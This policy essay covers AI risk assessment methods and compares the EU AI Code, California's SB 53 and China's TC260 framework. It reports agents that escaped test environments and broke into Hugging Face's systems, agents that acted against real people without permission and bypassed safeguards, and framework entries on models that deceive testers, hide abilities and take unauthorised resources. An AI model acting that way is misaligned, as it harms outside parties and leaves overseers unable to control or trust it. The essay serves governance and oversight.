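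Some scenarios are never modelled, so workshop participants warned that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the total risk. Fault trees can partly correct for this with a *leak* term, a probability for routes that the analysts left out. Suppose attackers can enter a network by phishing, which works 30 per cent of the time, or through outdated software, which works 40 per cent of the time. If they try both, they succeed 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58 per cent of the time. A leak of 10 per cent for all other routes raises this to about 62 per cent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that including a leak term would be normal practice, but set it to zero for simplicity.

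A leak term accounts for missing routes to a harm that is already in the model, but not for a harm that the model omits. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The growing loneliness of the users who come to depend on a chatbot would probably fall outside the method for the same reason.

### Using a model without trusting its total

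Supporters of quantitative models reply that, besides producing a total, the models help experts find the source of their disagreements. Suppose one expert thinks AI will make ransomware somewhat worse and another thinks it will make it much worse. Those words don't show why they disagree. If they each fill in the model of 100 attackers, the first may arrive at $8 million a year and the second at $40 million. Comparing their entries, they find that they differ only on the number of attempts, which the first puts at two a year and the second at ten. They can then look for evidence about how often attackers make attempts.

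Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing their numbers, and their own work supports it. Readers can notice the confusion over affiliates and gangs only because the paper shows its calculations. In a small test for the methodology paper, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a security expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. A test with one reviewer provides very little evidence, but the expert would have found it harder to object to a claim that attacks "often" succeed.

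A model can also rank safeguards when its total is unreliable. In the same example, suppose better backups would halve the last success rate and a new filter would cut the first from 50 to 40 per cent. Backups would reduce the loss from $8 million to $4 million, and the filter would reduce it to $6.4 million. Backups are the better choice whether there are 100 attackers or 1,000, so the ranking doesn't depend on the number of attackers, which is the most uncertain number in the model. It could still change if one of the assumed effects is wrong.

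This reply is convincing as long as people use the model in that way. The comparison between reactors and meteorites shows that a total can easily become better known than the assumptions behind it. The purpose also determines how good the evidence has to be. Rough estimates may be enough to choose between backups and a filter, but Jackson and colleagues note that deciding whether a risk is tolerable may need cautious upper limits. A developer can't get such a limit by adding up the estimates for nine scenarios, because any scenario added later can only increase the sum.

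## Risk lists in law and state guidance: the EU, California and China

A government that requires AI developers to assess risks has to decide which risks count, or at least how developers must look for them. The European Union names four risks and also tells developers to search for others. A California statute defines catastrophic risk by deaths, damage and a short list of causes. China publishes a much longer list as guidance and has revised it every year since 2024.

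### The search that the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models may pose *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products that use them. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model falls under these duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

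The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. A provider that chooses not to sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

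The part on systemic risk, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), follows the usual steps of risk management. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the provider must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

To identify systemic risks, the provider first lists any risks that could stem from the model, under the Act's five headings, which range from public health to society as a whole. It must consider incidents, near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. The chapter's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power.

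Whatever the search turns up, every signatory must also assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each identified risk, the provider writes scenarios. A manipulation scenario might describe a campaign that uses a model to run 10,000 fake accounts in the week before an election, including whom the campaign targets and how its false stories reach people who never talk to the model. The provider then tests the model, partly with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The result is close to Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, although the estimate doesn't have to be a number.

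The provider must also model each risk with methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define this phrase, and that California's law also leaves the details of risk assessment largely open. An undefined standard can rise as methods improve, without amendments to the Code, but it is hard to tell today whether a provider needs a full simulation, like the one for ransomware, or just a careful written argument. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also said the final version was not expected to include performance indicators, so the AI Office has few agreed measures of how well providers have searched for risks.

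### What the mandatory list leaves out

The literature offers a rough test of the four mandatory risks. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers that mentioned AI alongside terms such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact". Three researchers independently screened the 1,452 unique documents the search returned and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked 112 closely, kept 86, and sorted the risks in those 86 into 13 categories.

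| Categories in the review | Place in the EU chapter |
|---|---|
| Control; warfare | Mandatory, as loss of control and help with weapons |
| Security; information; democracy | Partly mandatory, through cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Discrimination; economy; environment; fundamental rights; harms to non-humans; power | Related examples for the open-ended search |
| Governance; irreversible change | Neither mandatory nor among the examples |

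Eight of the 13 categories are therefore not on the mandatory list. Omitting the last row matters least, since nobody can test a model for "governance failure". Omitting discrimination is more serious because providers can test for it, as the hiring example in the section on standards showed. The Act's introduction also lists it among the risks that international approaches had identified. An early draft of the Code put large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list, but the third draft left it to the provider's judgement.

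The review can't show that the other categories deserve as much attention as weapons, because Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. Their search terms also favour papers about society as a whole, so a study of how models help to design pathogens would not appear unless it used a phrase like "catastrophic risk". But the review does reveal a pattern in the omissions. It found that systemic risks tend to build up gradually, while most of the mandatory ones could cause a sudden disaster. OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks also favour risks that could cause sudden harm.

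In a statement reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters justified the narrow scope by arguing that the link to the most advanced capabilities is the core of the Act's definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow it. They also warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier.

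This is a fair reading of the Act, and it lets a few companies study a few risks in depth. But it limits what the open-ended search can achieve. Suppose a provider considers the risk that users will grow lonelier because they depend on its chatbot for company. Public mental health is among the chapter's examples, so the risk goes on the first list. The provider then observes that much weaker chatbots have the same effect, concludes that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and takes it off the list. The AI Office could object that a more capable companion holds people's attention better, or that the Act's introduction treats reach as a reason for concern, but it isn't obvious whether either objection would succeed.

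Even the Commission's public description of the duties doesn't quite match the chapter. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission named cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. That summary omits weapons and includes fundamental rights, which fall under the open-ended search.

### Signatures and enforcement

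By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and about 20 other companies had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign.

Published documents suggest that the mandatory list has changed what companies write down. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but it included harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote to meet its legal duties. That entry has no measurable tiers, which the chapter seems to require for each of the four mandatory risks, so OpenAI may not yet fully comply.

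Outsiders can check little beyond such headings. A company's framework describes the process only in general terms. A reader could compare it line by line with a sample framework by METR (2025), which marks which measure of the Code each passage comes from and includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But the results for a particular model go to the AI Office in a separate report, and companies have to publish at most a summary. The chapter also requires outside evaluators, but exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator.

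The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The EU's reported steps so far are requests for information and a warning. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September a journalist asked a Commission spokesman about OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the spokesman replied that providers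 should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

The AI Office depends on companies for much of its information. The Chinese-language news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complaining that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

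It also has few people to read what companies send. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's drafters had wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100. If ten providers each release four major models a year, the unit has roughly one person for each assessment. If the threshold comes to cover 200 models, each person has five or six assessments. Someone with that workload can confirm that a report covers the four mandatory risks, but will struggle to identify risks the provider failed to think of.

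### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of three causes:

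- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who warn of dangers. It sets no safety level that a model must reach before release. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a model for transparency measures that generate evidence, the kind of process rule Casper and colleagues favoured.

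The definition clearly excludes some harms. In the ransomware scenario from the previous section, each successful attack cost about $0.8 million, so a single incident would have to cost 1,250 times as much to count. Attacks in which gangs direct the AI themselves would also fall outside the clause on cyberattacks, because people would be overseeing it. If a chatbot wrongly reassures 10,000 patients, their deaths don't count either, however many die, because they aren't a single incident and misleading medical advice isn't a listed cause.

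These exclusions are deliberate. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes how the bill dropped most of the controversial provisions of the vetoed SB 1047, including a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill also removed the attorney general's proposed power to make rules. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

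### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems on their own. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, although it seems to fit the third cause in the statute, a model that evades control. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require that someone is hurt or that a catastrophe occurs. The law could therefore leave out near misses that show where the next accident might come from.

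*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, is the fullest account of the first year of California's law. It reports that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered databases without permission. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. California's officials still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports. The paper recommends stronger outside evaluation, better information on serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research.

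The Carnegie report concludes that SB 53 is a critical first step but shouldn't be the last. That is probably right, though the report's writers aren't neutral. The law's approach comes from a 2025 report for Newsom by Bommasani and colleagues, and Scott Singer was one of its leading authors. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

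The "verify" half of the approach is weaker. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and expects officials to rely on the press, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Another new law provides for state-approved auditors, but developers don't have to use them.

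### Three editions of China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It creates no legal duties of its own. It classifies risks, suggests technical countermeasures, and advises developers, operators and users. The first edition appeared in September 2024, the second in September 2025, and the third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in 2026.

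| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main groups of risk | Flaws in the technology; harms from its use | The same two, plus wider effects on society | The same three |
| Loss of control | A future possibility, under ethics | A wider effect on society, and the subject of a guiding principle | Still a wider effect, but related behaviour also appears as a flaw in models |
| AI agents | No class of their own | No class of their own | Their own class and an appendix |
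| Robots and other AI with a body | No class of their own | No class of their own | Their own class |
| Grading of risks | None | Principles for grading | Principles for grading, in an appendix |

The most interesting change concerns loss of control, which the committee treated in 2024 as something that might happen one day, alongside other ethical questions. In the 2026 edition, the ordinary flaws that models may have include taking permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A developer can look for such behaviour in its current model. The committee still lists escape from human control as a possible wider effect.

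TC260 gives several reasons for the revision. Models have improved at long tasks, memory and reasoning, and have moved from answering questions to carrying out work. AI has made cyberattacks more automated, and its connections to machines let failures spread into the physical world. The committee also sees signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and asks whether people will be able to predict and control the pace.

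A box in the new edition describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. If this refers to the Hugging Face incident, the committee updated its list within about two months. It could act that quickly partly because the list is not binding, so no legislature had to approve the update.

The committee grades risks by dimensions such as where people use the AI, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. The same model would get a low grade if it booked tables for one restaurant and a much higher one if it helped run a national power grid. Because none of these three dimensions is a probability, the committee can grade a new product before it has any record of accidents, but two products with the same grade may fail at very different rates. A companion chatbot is also hard to grade, because it reaches many people in a setting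 that looks harmless.

TC260's list includes some slow and private harms. Its class for robots covers emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, so it gives lonely users more attention than the European and Californian lists do. But politics affects this list, as it did NIST's. TC260 counts supply risks among the flaws in the technology and blames them on certain countries' export controls. It refers to industry reports and research without naming them, so readers can't repeat its selection or tell what it considered and rejected.

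### Risks that arise before release

Agents besides OpenAI's also caused trouble during tests in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission in one of its routine cybersecurity tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

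AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) concludes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. A developer that begins listing risks shortly before release is therefore too late. The institute wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later become formal standards, and doesn't seek to impose requirements.

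Risk identification itself creates part of the danger. To find out the worst a model can do, testers may switch off its safeguards and give it powerful tools, and both make an escape more harmful. The risk list for a test therefore has to cover harm to people who will never use the product, such as the owners of any computer the model could reach from the test environment.

Existing rules cover this stage, but less strictly. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and that SB 53, New York's law and the EU Code all require plans for the risks of internal use. The Code also calls for evaluations throughout development, but these can be "lighter-touch", and the full assessment is due only before a model goes on the market. Suppose a company starts using a model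 internally on 1 March and releases it on 1 May. If an agent escaped on 20 March, the company might not yet have completed the full assessment, and it would not have missed a deadline.

### Fixed lists and open-ended duties

A fixed list of risks is easier to enforce than an open-ended duty to identify them. If a company's framework doesn't cover nuclear weapons, an official can see that in minutes and the company can't dispute it. To enforce an open-ended duty, the official has to name a risk the company missed and show that a competent search would have found it. That is easiest after someone has been hurt, when almost any risk looks obvious. With a list, companies also know in advance what they have to do, which matters if the penalty is 3 per cent of turnover.

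However, lists go out of date. According to Moses, new Californian laws usually take effect the following January. If it takes ten months to draft, pass and apply an amendment, the length of software task that AI can complete will have grown about sevenfold in that time, at the rate METR reported in November. The Code's drafters suggested two years between reviews, during which task length would grow about a hundredfold at the same rate. Longer tasks don't create new risks in proportion, but the Hugging Face incident shows how quickly a definition can become outdated. SB 53 was less than a year old, and it had been written with models that evade control in mind.

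Open-ended duties can adapt in principle, but they give companies a reason not to look very hard. Under the EU Code, each risk that a provider identifies requires scenarios, tests, a risk model and monitoring. Suppose this takes ten staff-months per risk. A company that stops at the four mandatory risks needs 40 staff-months, while one that searches conscientiously and finds three more needs 70. The first company is punished only if somebody notices what it missed. Conscientious companies will still search, and some may find a risk in time to avoid an expensive accident, but the duty is meant for companies that are less conscientious.

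The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to combine targeted laws against known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, because each has limitations on its own. The EU follows similar reasoning in combining a short mandatory list with a wider search, and its design is the best of the three in this section. It also has an advantage over California's because the AI Office can tell signatories about a newly discovered risk, which they must take into account in their next search, without waiting for a legislature to act.

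The weakness is that providers have little reason to publish the list of risks they considered and then dropped, even though it is the best evidence of how widely they searched. The AI Office could already request this list under its power to demand information. If a provider had recorded that it excluded emotional dependence because older models also cause it, officials could at least challenge that reasoning.
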